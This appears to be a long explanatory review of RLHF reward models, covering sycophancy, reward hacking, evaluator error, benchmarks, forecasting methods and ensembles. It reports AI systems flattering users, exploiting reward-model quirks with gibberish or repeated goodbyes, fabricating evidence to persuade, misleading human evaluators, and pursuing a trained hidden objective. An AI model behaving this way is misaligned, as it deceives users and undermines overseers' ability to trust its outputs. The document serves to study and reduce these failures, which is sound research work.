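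*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how several tests missed the model's sycophancy. OpenAI's evaluations before release did not detect it. The company had asked its testers to look at tone and style but not sycophancy, though some said that the model seemed slightly "off". OpenAI also ran A/B tests, giving the new version to some users and the old one to others, and the users' positive reactions persuaded it to release the new version.

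If users tend to like flattery at first, a model trained on their reactions will flatter them more, and A/B tests like those, which also depend on users' reactions, will count this as an improvement. OpenAI's account fits what other researchers have found about agreement in preference data, but it is a company's diagnosis of its own mistake. OpenAI hasn't published an experiment that removes only the new signal from the update, so its account can't show how much of the change came from the thumbs ratings.

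### Training on heart reactions

Meta ran a similar experiment and published the numbers. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that people can give to replies from the company's chatbot. Only about 0.1% of replies receive one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would get a heart, then combined it with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. They kept the weights for helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, and trained three assistants with different weights for hearts:

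| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

Each assistant answered at least a million prompts from real users. The 28% increase is statistically clear but amounts to only about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. In the researchers' own tests, the average helpfulness score fell by 4% with the smaller weight and 16% with the larger one.

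The reward model learned to favor the word "bye" because people often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Saying goodbye doesn't make a reply better, but the policy could say it at any time. With the larger weight, the assistant sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was still typing. Both assistants trained on hearts also became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Their replies did not get longer, because the researchers had made the reward model's scores depend little on length.

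In an earlier test on ten previous versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts from real users. But none of those versions had been trained to earn hearts, so the test could not show how a policy trained to do so would behave. Han and colleagues also found that the reward model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones and that it penalised justified refusals. They relied on the other two rewards to make up for this.

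### High scores for gibberish

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, looked beyond features of ordinary writing such as length, tone and agreement, and searched for meaningless texts that score highly. Their main target was an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the usual test of reward models.

The researchers used a language model to generate the texts, but replaced every token it produced with another one according to a fixed random list, so that "dog" might always become "Enumeration". The result was a jumble of code fragments and words from many languages. The reward model scored this text, and the researchers used GRPO with no KL penalty to train the language model to get higher scores. In a second version of the attack, they decoded one model's token numbers with another model's vocabulary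 instead of using the random list.

They then tested both attacks on 100 new prompts, with eight texts for each:

| Text | Average score | Share that outscored GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answers written by GPT-5 | 17.5 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | 0% |
| Gibberish from mismatched vocabularies | 33.6 | 97.6% |
| Gibberish from the random list | 43.8 | 100% |

The trained attacker responded to a request for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog with strings of programming terms. The reward model scored this response 43.75 and GPT-5's story 30.63. The attacks also worked on a second reward model, built on Alibaba's Qwen3, which scored at least 92% of the attack texts higher than GPT-5's answers.

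This reward model correctly gave low scores to most random tokens, so it doesn't overrate everything unfamiliar. But some of the vast number of texts unlike its training data get enormous scores, and an optimiser can find them using only the scores. It is also hard to predict which texts will score highly. When Zhang and colleagues cut the texts from the second attack from 2,048 tokens to 1,792, the average score dropped from above 30 to about 7.

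An ordinary policy would be unlikely to find such texts, because it starts out writing normal language and a KL penalty discourages it from stopping. This attack had no such penalty and forced the output to be gibberish. We can therefore infer little from the high scores about how often RLHF goes wrong in practice. They are strong evidence, though, that a reward model can rank at the top of a benchmark of readable answers and still be unsafe to optimise against without limits.

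### Values from the starting model

Some of a reward model's preferences come from the language model it is built on, because training on a modest number of labels changes only part of what the language model has learned. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier findings that reward models trained on the same data can behave very differently on unfamiliar text.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten open reward models using lists of words that psychologists have linked to particular values. Reward models built on Llama favoured words about agency, meaning a person's own goals and achievements, while those built on Gemma favoured words about communion, meaning bonds with other people.

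The difference remained when the reward models were trained on the same preference data with the same procedure, so the starting model must have caused it. The researchers also traced it to the probabilities that the starting language models gave to these words. A developer who changes the starting model may change what the assistant learns to favor, even with the same annotators and instructions. However, scores for words are only indirect evidence about scores for complete answers, because many other features affect the reward for a complete answer.

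### A model trained to exploit known biases

A policy usually finds a reward model's biases by trial and error, but it could also learn about them from text, since language models train on research papers like the ones above. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to learn about such biases and exploit them, as a test case for researchers who look for hidden aims in AI systems.

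Researchers first trained a language model on generated documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models. One was that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, whether or not it suits the dish. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and held back the other five. The model exploited those five too, although training had never rewarded it for doing so. It had apparently learned a general aim, to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, rather than 47 separate habits.

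The set-up was highly artificial. Marks and colleagues described 52 largely fictional biases to the model, then trained it directly to exploit all but five, which they held out. Ordinary RLHF includes neither step, so it is unclear how often a policy would develop such an aim without them.

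## What does the assistant learn when the annotators are wrong?

Some of the shortcuts above are prediction errors, in which the reward model scores a text higher than people would. A reward model that predicted the average rating of every response exactly would still reward the mistakes that annotators share.

In the earlier history example, a fluent answer with a wrong date deserved a 2 but got a 4 from a hurried annotator. If hurried annotators' ratings average 4, a model trained with squared error learns to predict 4. Collecting more ratings averages out random disagreement between annotators but leaves the shared error of 2 points, so the model learns to predict 4 more reliably.

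The policy then learns from the reward model's scores. If a fluent answer with the wrong date scores 4 and a duller answer with the right date scores 3.5, the policy gains half a point by writing the fluent one.

### People approved more wrong answers after training

Wen and colleagues tested whether this happens with human readers on two tasks. One was the programming task described earlier, in which a program earned the reward by passing its two simplest tests. The other was question answering. Each question was about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and had two possible answers. The policy picked one and wrote an argument for it. Groups of three to five readers with no time limit had already decided which answer was right.

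For the questions, the researchers trained one policy with a reward model that imitated people's judgements of such arguments and another with a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes.

Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and nobody knew whether an answer or program was written before or after training.

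| Task and reward | Change in approval of all answers | Wrong verdicts | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that it fell by 1.8 points for the policy trained on Chatbot Arena votes. In the first row, readers' verdicts were wrong more often than random guesses would have been. The readers had not become lazier, since they used the full three minutes both times, and the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training.

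Before training, the policies also invented evidence, but readers often noticed that it was irrelevant. After training, the invented evidence was more convincing, and the arguments no longer switched sides halfway through. Faulty programs became harder to read and often passed every test a student thought of. For one problem, the original model's program passed 58% of the full set of tests, and its error was easy to find. The trained model's program passed 27%, but it passed all the student's tests.

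The researchers also trained policies with actual correctness as the reward. Correctness then rose, and people's approval of wrong answers increased much less. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the harm.

### An objection to the set-up

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found serious problems in the question-answering task. The training software cut each passage to about 480 tokens, and GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of the questions as unanswerable from the remaining text. The reward models were not given the passage at all. The policy therefore usually lacked the information to find the right answer, and the reward model could not recognise it, so the policy had little to learn except how to sound convincing.

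The critics reran the Chatbot Arena version with a newer language model, a prompt that asked for reasoning before the answer, and the full passage given to both the language model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model and prompt but cut the passages short again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the full passage therefore seems to explain most of the improvement.

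Chandna and colleagues report that the original researchers defended the limited information as realistic for human evaluation. People do often judge text without reading the sources, but the readers in this study had the passage, so the reward model had less information than the people it was supposed to imitate.

The objection is weaker for programming. The software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code and could explain some of the loss of readability, but most of the descriptions were complete. The critics also did not repeat the human evaluations, so nobody knows how many wrong answers people would approve after the corrected training. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but dispute how strong its effect is in ordinary RLHF. The question-answering figures are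 best read as showing what happens when the reward hardly depends on the truth.

### Later experiments

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied shopping assistants trained with RLHF to satisfy users immediately. A shopper wanted a particular feature but could see only the products' prices. The researchers varied what the assistant knew about the cheapest product and recorded how often it claimed that the product had the feature. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

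| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Missing information does not explain the result in the last row, because the assistant had the correct fact. The researchers also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to answers in a multiple-choice question. These estimates changed less than its claims did, so training seems to have weakened the link between the model's beliefs and what it told the shopper. A language model classified the claims, and the training aimed at immediate satisfaction, a narrower target than most developers use.

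In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (October 2026) rewarded a language model directly for persuasion, using records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey. A small model played the prosecutor and a larger one played a juror, who reported a probability of conviction after each of three exchanges. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence and was rewarded almost entirely for raising that probability.

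For the 4-billion-parameter prosecutor, the average rise with a juror that started at 0.1 grew from 0.49 to 0.86 over 100 training steps. Fabricated claims increased from about one per trial to more than six. Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with larger rises, but the reward did not distinguish them from fabrication. No person took part, so the experiment cannot show that people would have believed the fabrications.

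### Truth and predicted belief fit the same labels

These experiments cover errors that somebody could check, but the problem is harder when nobody can. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. People judge its plans by looking at the predicted camera footage, but a clever plan might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The AI must have represented the trick somewhere in order to predict the footage. The researchers ask how to train it to report such facts.

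The obvious method is to train it on questions that people can answer and hope that it answers the harder ones honestly. Two very different models could result. A *direct translator* reports what the AI itself has worked out. A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the same footage, and reports that. The same ambiguity affects a model trained to judge programs:

| Program | Annotator's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
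|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Obvious bug | Faulty | Faulty | Faulty |
| Subtle bug that people miss | Correct | Faulty | Correct |

If the training data contains only the first two kinds of program, both models fit every label, and adding more programs of those kinds would not separate them. If the data also contains mislabelled programs with subtle bugs, the human simulator fits the labels better, so training favours it. A reward model that predicts ratings perfectly is a human simulator in this sense.

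Friedl, Ward and colleagues proved versions of both claims in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). If the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, any model capable enough to earn the most reward in every situation must simulate the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator. No method can rule this out if it relies only on behaviour and does not favour one equally capable model over another.

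The second result establishes a possibility but not its likelihood. When several models fit the data equally well, real training methods are more likely to produce some than others. They might tend to produce the honest one, for instance because reporting a known fact takes less computation than simulating a person. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight but see no guarantee of it. The proofs also assume that the model and its developers use the same concepts, which may not be true of a very advanced system.

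### What would tell them apart

Developers can distinguish a model that gives the true answer from one that gives the answer people believe by comparing their answers, but only in cases where people are wrong and someone knows the truth. Developers can create such cases. In the vault example, one person could secretly tamper with the camera and then label footage that fools everyone else. Similarly, a developer can test a reward model by planting errors in texts and checking whether the model gives those texts lower scores.

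This test catches a model that imitates hurried annotators, but it may not catch one that imitates an unusually careful person. Such a model could find every error a person can plant and still miss one that depends on something no person understands.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe another test, which uses pairs of situations that look identical to a person. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has taken it and hacked the camera. A human simulator gives the same answer in both because a person would see the same footage, while a direct translator can answer differently. Different answers are a good sign but don't prove honesty, since a model could react to the hidden facts and still report them wrongly.

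Researchers can also look inside the model with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property, such as whether a statement is true, from the model's hidden states. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple probes could usually recover the right answer even when the output was wrong.

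Wen and colleagues adapted a probing method that had almost perfectly detected flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it on a trigger. On their own policy, which had learned to mislead through RLHF, the method was little better than guessing. A probe can find only what a model represents, and a small model may write a faulty program without representing that it is faulty. The trial experiment gives some support for this explanation. Wei and colleagues showed prosecutors their own fabricated claims, and later versions were more likely to accept the same claims as true.

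### Helping the annotator find the error

The main response to these problems is to help annotators judge better. If a model can point out errors that annotators would otherwise miss, their ratings will depend more on the truth. Annotators still decide the rating, unlike in methods where an AI judge replaces them.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to write critiques of summaries. People who could read these critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. The critiques also helped people find the intended flaw about 50% more often in summaries written to mislead. The researchers also found signs that even large models can detect flaws that they don't mention in their critiques.

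OpenAI later applied the idea to code with a model called CriticGPT. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues report that annotators preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases on code with naturally occurring errors. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that annotators had rated as flawless, but it sometimes invented bugs. People working with it caught about as many real bugs as the model alone but reported fewer invented ones.

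False alarms matter most when errors are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are faulty, and a critic flags 80% of the faulty answers and 10% of the sound ones. It raises 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones. An annotator who trusts every alarm would mark down more good answers than bad, so annotators need to be able to check the critic's claims. Checking a claim is often easier than finding the fault unaided, because a critique can identify the line of code or the sentence in the source.

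These gains do not yet show that critiques prevent a policy from learning to mislead. A policy trained on ratings from annotators who use critics would be rewarded for errors that both the annotators and the critics miss. Wen and colleagues point out that most aids for evaluators, apart from the 2022 critiques, had not been tested on subtle, misleading errors.

Finding an error also helps only if it changes the reward. In the trial experiment, training prosecutors to detect fabrications did not reliably make their arguments more honest. Combining guidance on acceptable methods, a few honest examples and a penalty for misleading tactics gave the best balance between persuasion and honesty. Fabrications were unusually easy to identify in this experiment because every case came with a fixed list of evidence.

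Christiano and colleagues argue that AI help for annotators has a limit even if the helpers are honest. A model can learn from data to predict something accurately without learning to explain it. Teaching people everything the model has learned might take far more computation than training it did, and annotators cannot judge whatever remains unexplained.

### Expert annotators and outcomes

Giving annotators more time and using more expert ones would prevent many ordinary mistakes. A 5,000-token passage has roughly 3,750 words and takes about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so readers with three minutes could cover only a fifth of it. Readers without a time limit were reliable enough for the researchers to treat their combined verdicts as the truth. The obstacles are cost and the shortage of specialists described earlier. Experts can also share a mistaken belief, and a reward model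 trained on their ratings would learn it.

Developers can wait to collect ratings until people have seen whether the assistant's advice worked. A shopper who is told that a television has the right feature is pleased at once, but may give a lower rating after unpacking it and finding the feature missing. Since waiting is slow, *RLHS* (2025) proposes showing evaluators a simulated outcome before they rate the advice. In simulations of three advisory tasks and in experiments with people, assistants trained this way were more useful than those trained on immediate feedback, and satisfaction stayed high. The simulation has to predict the outcome correctly, and *RLHS* notes that a simple one may fail when consequences unfold over many stages.

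Some outcomes can be checked directly, such as whether an answer is correct, but Wang and colleagues note in their survey of reward hacking that this check cannot distinguish sound reasoning from a lucky guess with an invented justification. With two possible answers, a policy that guesses is right half the time, and each time it is right, training also rewards whatever argument it gave.

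## Can a reward model's usefulness be judged before training?

The most direct way to test a reward model is to train an assistant with it and ask people to judge the result. This is slow and expensive, and if the assistant turns out badly, the training settings may be at fault instead of the reward model. The people who judge the assistant may also make the same mistakes as the people who rated the reward model's training data. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that failures in training and evaluation will then be correlated. Developers therefore want cheaper tests that they can run on the reward model alone.

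### Accuracy and the benchmarks built on it

The usual test measures accuracy on pairs of responses that the reward model has not seen, where one response in each pair is labeled as better. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the better response gets the higher score. Random guessing gives 50%. Only the order of the two scores matters, so a gap of 0.01 points counts the same as a gap of 10.

*RewardBench* (2024), the first widely used benchmark of this kind, has 2,985 such pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning. It soon became too easy. One 70-billion-parameter model scored 95.0%, according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026). Some high scores were also suspect, because 4,957 training pairs in a popular dataset from the company Skywork overlapped with the benchmark's prompts. Skywork later removed those pairs.

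Its successor is harder. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, collected 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests from real users. In most of the test, the reward model has to score one correct response above three wrong ones, so guessing gives only 25%. A model that beat each wrong response 90% of the time, independently, would get all three right only 73% of the time. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original. These are the results for the best one at the time, an 8-billion-parameter model called Skywork-Reward-V2:

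| Part of the test | What the reward model has to do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Spot false statements | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | Check rules such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | Pick the correct solution | 77.6 |
| Safety | Tell when an assistant should refuse | 96.7 |
| Focus | Reject answers that miss the question | 98.4 |
| Ties | Treat equally correct answers alike | 81.2 |
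| Average | | 84.1 |

The last part includes requests such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong answer, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gaps among the right ones. Otherwise, a policy might gain more from always saying "red" than from being correct.

In May 2026, *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reported a score above the previous record of 84.1 for a system that combines a language-model judge with written criteria and automatic checks. A month later, Skywork-Reward-V2 ranked second in the comparison in *Skill-RM* (2026). An average can hide large differences across categories. A judge in *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) beat the Skywork model 81.9 to 64.1 on precise instructions but lost 72.4 to 96.7 on safety.

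Another benchmark, RM-Bench, tests whether a reward model scores a wrong response above a correct one because it is better presented. In its hard pairs, the wrong response is more polished. An older Skywork model with 27 billion parameters scored 88.9% on the easy pairs but 42.1% on the hard ones, which is worse than guessing. A version of Skywork-Reward-V2 trained on 40 million pairs scored 93.5% on the hard pairs, according to *Patterning in Practice* (2026).

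### Does higher accuracy give a better assistant?

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested this by using nine popular, high-scoring reward models to train separate copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Every reward model scored the same 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and the researchers trained each copy with DPO on pairs chosen by its reward model's scores. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes comparing the copies, without knowing which was which.

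The original Llama had an Arena score of 1178, and the trained copies ranged from 1172 to 1216. Four of the nine reward models brought no improvement. RewardBench scores would have been a poor guide to which ones, because they correlated negatively with the final ranking.

Accuracy on about 16,000 earlier Chatbot Arena votes was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.77. This rose to 0.80 when the researchers gave more weight to each reward model's weakest categories of prompt, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weak spot. But with only nine models, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95, by a standard approximation. The test votes and the final votes also came from visitors to the same website, so a reward model that scored their preferred style highly would have done well on both.

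To get more cases, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, used reward models instead of people to supply the true reward. This is a different team from the one that studied misleading answers. They trained ten reward models on the same comparisons, but flipped a different share of the labels for each. Each model served in turn as the true reward, and the other nine served as imperfect substitutes. For each pairing, the researchers divided the gain in true reward from optimising the substitute by the gain from optimising the true reward itself. A ratio of 0.6 means optimising the substitute produced 60% of the gain.

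The rank correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Substitutes with nearly equal accuracy could still have quite different ratios. Accuracy may predict less in practice, because flipped labels cause random errors, while real reward models tend to make systematic ones, such as overrating long answers.

Test pairs of middling and poor responses gave the best predictions for best-of-n, while pairs of very good and middling responses worked best for PPO, probably because PPO pushes the policy further towards high-scoring text. Using five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation for PPO only slightly, from 0.64 to 0.67.

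Malik and colleagues ran the largest comparison, using 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses on seven tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and following instructions. The correlation between a model's RewardBench 2 score and its average result across the seven tests was 0.87.

The results were different for reinforcement learning. The researchers ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting from an assistant that averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 produced assistants of about the same quality, close to the 60.3 that DPO reached with the same preference data. Low scores still somewhat predicted poor results.

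These findings can be reconciled by looking at which models were tested. The 113 models ranged from weak to excellent, and accuracy distinguishes well between models that far apart in quality. Frick and colleagues chose their nine from the top of a leaderboard, where differences in accuracy are small and other properties can matter more.

Malik and colleagues found that PPO often failed to improve the assistant when the reward model and the policy came from different starting models, even if the reward model had one of the highest benchmark scores. Results also suffered when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. The researchers therefore advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own starting model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

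### The same ranking at different speeds

A reward model can rank every response correctly and still train a policy slowly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain that this happens when the reward model gives similar scores to the responses the policy is likely to write. They measure the spread of these scores by their variance, the average squared difference between a response's reward and the policy's average reward.

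Suppose two reward models score four responses to a prompt:

| Response | Chance that the policy writes it | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 20% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Fair | 60% | 0.6 | 0.98 |
| Poor | 20% | 0.2 | 0.96 |
| Gibberish | Almost zero | 0.0 | 0.00 |

Both rewards run from 0 to 1 and rank the responses identically, so both have an accuracy of 100%. But the second uses nearly its whole range to separate gibberish from everything else, and the policy hardly ever writes gibberish.

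With the first reward, the policy's average is 0.6, and the good response has an advantage of 0.4. With the second, the average is 0.98 and the advantage is 0.02, so each update is one-twentieth as large. If the steps are small and there is no KL penalty, the policy goes through the same changes with either reward but needs about 20 times as many steps with the second.

The variance is 0.064 for the first reward and 0.00016 for the second, which is 400 times smaller. Razin and colleagues prove a general lower limit on training time that is inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance, so the limit is about 7 times higher for the second reward. They also prove, for a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each response, that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward and fast with a very inaccurate one. The inaccurate reward only has to give one good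 response a much higher score than all the others.

In the experiments, ArmoRM served as the true reward and the policy was a small language model with 2.8 billion parameters. The researchers trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, and made a sixth by squeezing ArmoRM's own scores together without changing their order. They put all the rewards on a common scale before training:

| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses |
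|---|---|---|
| Five trained reward models | 0.31 to 0.63 | 59% to 66% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.26 | 100% |
| ArmoRM with squeezed scores | 0.11 | 100% |

The squeezed version raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate models. For roughly the first two passes through the prompts, one of the trained models worked better than ArmoRM. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, 0.94. These are not typical values, because they come from a handful of rewards, one of which the researchers built to be slow.

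A large spread in scores doesn't help if the scores are wrong. In a second experiment with four public reward models, training with the one that had the largest variance raised that model's own reward the most, but its inaccuracy kept the true reward from rising as much. Which of the four worked best also depended on the language model being trained, since responses that are common for one language model may be rare for another. A single leaderboard ranking therefore can't show which reward model is best for each language model.

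Developers can sometimes correct a small spread. Multiplying the second reward in the example by 20 would remove the difference in speed. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would also remove it, at the risk of amplifying noise, but Razin and colleagues' main experiments used a method without that division. The spread makes no difference for best-of-n.

Measuring the spread takes only a sample of the policy's responses, with no human labels. Testing accuracy on those responses is harder to get right. In *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) found this for models that check one part of a task. Suppose an answer succeeds only if it is both correct and in the right format, and a checker judges the format perfectly. Before the policy was trained on a set of school mathematics problems, 16% of its failures had the right format. Afterwards, 96% did. The checker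 gives those failures the same score as a success, so the chance that it scores a random success above a random failure, counting ties as half, fell from 0.92 to 0.52. That is close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, even though the checker made no mistakes about format. Cieślak and Łubiński recommend testing such a model on failures of the kind it is meant to detect, and keeping some of those failures in the data when retraining it.

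### Forecasting the gain from repeated ratings

Accuracy and spread can help a developer choose between reward models, but they don't show how much people's ratings will improve. In October 2026, Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, proposed a forecast called PACE (Proxy Alignment and Curvature Expansion). It needs a few hundred texts that the reward model has scored and at least two people have rated. It treats optimisation as an exponential reweighting of these texts towards high scores, as in the formula for the best policy. At a KL divergence of d from the original distribution,

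expected gain in human rating ≈ A × √d + B × d.

The first coefficient measures how well the scores match people's ratings:

A = √2 × correlation between scores and ratings × standard deviation of the ratings.

A is large if ratings rise with scores and if the texts differ enough in quality for selection to matter. B shows whether the gain speeds up or levels off as optimisation concentrates on the highest scores. To calculate it, let Z be a text's score in standard deviations above or below the mean, and J its human rating minus the average rating:

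B = average of (J × Z²) − ⅔ × average of (J × Z) × average of Z³.

The first part is negative if texts with extreme scores, high or low, tend to have below-average ratings. The second part adjusts for lopsided scores and is zero if the scores are symmetric. When A is positive and B is negative, the gain begins to level off.

Take five texts, of which the reward model overrates the last:

| Text | Reward model's score | Average human rating |
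|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 |

Here A is 1.0 and B is −0.7. At d = 0.10, the forecast is 0.32 − 0.07 = 0.25 points. The exact reweighting gives 0.24, so including the B term removes most of the error from using A alone.

Choi and colleagues tested PACE on human ratings of news summaries (SummEval), machine translations (WMT) and stories (OpenMEVA). In these tests, one annotator's ratings played the part of the reward model's scores, and the other annotators supplied the human ratings. In a fourth test, GPT-4o scored the news summaries. The researchers estimated A and B from 30% of the texts, forecast the gain on the other 70%, and repeated this with 50 random splits. The table shows the average error at d = 0.10, in each dataset's own units:

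| Forecast | Summaries | Summaries, GPT-4o scores | Translations | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.017 | 0.012 | 0.085 | 0.015 |
| A only | 0.031 | 0.017 | 0.130 | 0.016 |
| Reliability only | 0.088 | 0.151 | 0.623 | 0.021 |
| No gain | 0.215 | 0.068 | 0.852 | 0.333 |

The "reliability only" forecast uses how much the scores and ratings vary, and assumes that scoring errors are unrelated to quality. The error of the "no gain" forecast equals the average gain, so PACE's errors were about 4% to 17% of that gain. Adding B made little difference for stories.

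More flexible methods, which fit a curve from scores to human ratings, did about as well as PACE when they had the same information. PACE's main attraction is that it sums up a reward model in two numbers with a clear meaning. The two groups of texts could share prompts and come from the same systems, so the tests don't show that a forecast will hold for new kinds of request. Coefficients from one dataset gave better forecasts on another than assuming no gain, but fresh ratings from the new dataset reduced the error.

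B is the less dependable coefficient. When the researchers made 1% of the scores in the story data extremely high, the new estimates of B had almost no correlation with the old ones (−0.11). A second expert rating per summary cut the average error in B by about a third. A developer who has 300 texts with one rating each would need 300 more ratings, which can be reused for other reward models scored on the same texts.

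PACE applies only to mild optimisation. Choi and colleagues checked it mainly up to d = 0.10, and even best-of-2 usually reaches a d of about 0.19. PACE can't forecast the fall in quality under strong optimisation. In the five-text example, optimising until only text 5 remained would bring the gain back to zero, but the formula would still forecast a gain of 0.14.

The researchers also compared the forecast with real training, using DPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model in three runs on 968 pairs chosen by a Skywork reward model. A second reward model, not used in training, took the place of human raters. At an average KL divergence of 0.04, PACE forecast a gain of about 0.038 on the second model's scale. Ideal reweighting would have given 0.042, but the trained policy gained only 0.021, about half the forecast. Part of the policy's KL divergence may have come from changes that don't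 affect the reward.

The researchers calculated the policy's gain by reweighting 32 existing responses to each of 200 new prompts according to how training had changed each response's probability. The policy wrote no new responses for this test and nobody rated any, so PACE has not yet been shown to predict how much people will prefer a trained assistant.

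## Which remedies work, and how well?

Developers have tried to prevent overoptimisation by changing the reward model, how training uses its scores, the data it learns from, or the kind of judge that supplies the score. Researchers have mostly tested these remedies with a gold model or another AI judge, so an improvement usually means another model rates the result higher.

### Ensembles

A reward model may overrate a response for an accidental reason, such as the order in which it saw its training data. An ensemble, a group of reward models that score the same response, helps if its members make different mistakes. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons, changing only the order of the data and the random starting weights of the output layer. They combined the scores by taking the mean,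 the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance, which penalises disagreement.

Suppose five reward models score two responses:

| Response | Scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 4 | 4.0 |
| Poor | 9, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 4.2 | 3 | 1.3 |

The mean favours the poor response because one member is badly wrong, while the two cautious rules favour the sound one.

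Coste and colleagues used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and reward models with 44 million. When they picked the best of up to 12,500 responses, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% compared with a single reward model. After they flipped 25% of the training labels to imitate disagreement between annotators, the gain was up to about 75%, though quality still eventually fell when they averaged the ensemble's scores. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty (β = 0.01). With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times larger, and the policy improved much less.

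Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using human comparisons. They pretrained the same language model five times with different random seeds, then built five reward models on each version. The 25 largest reward models had almost the same accuracy on new pairs of summaries, about 71%. But two of them built on different versions disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 summaries was best.

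That variety made ensembles more useful. Summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the original policy's summaries 85.3% of the time. The win rate rose to 87.3% with five reward models built on the same version, and to 90% with one from each version. A larger reward model trained on the same comparisons judged the summaries, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' mistakes.

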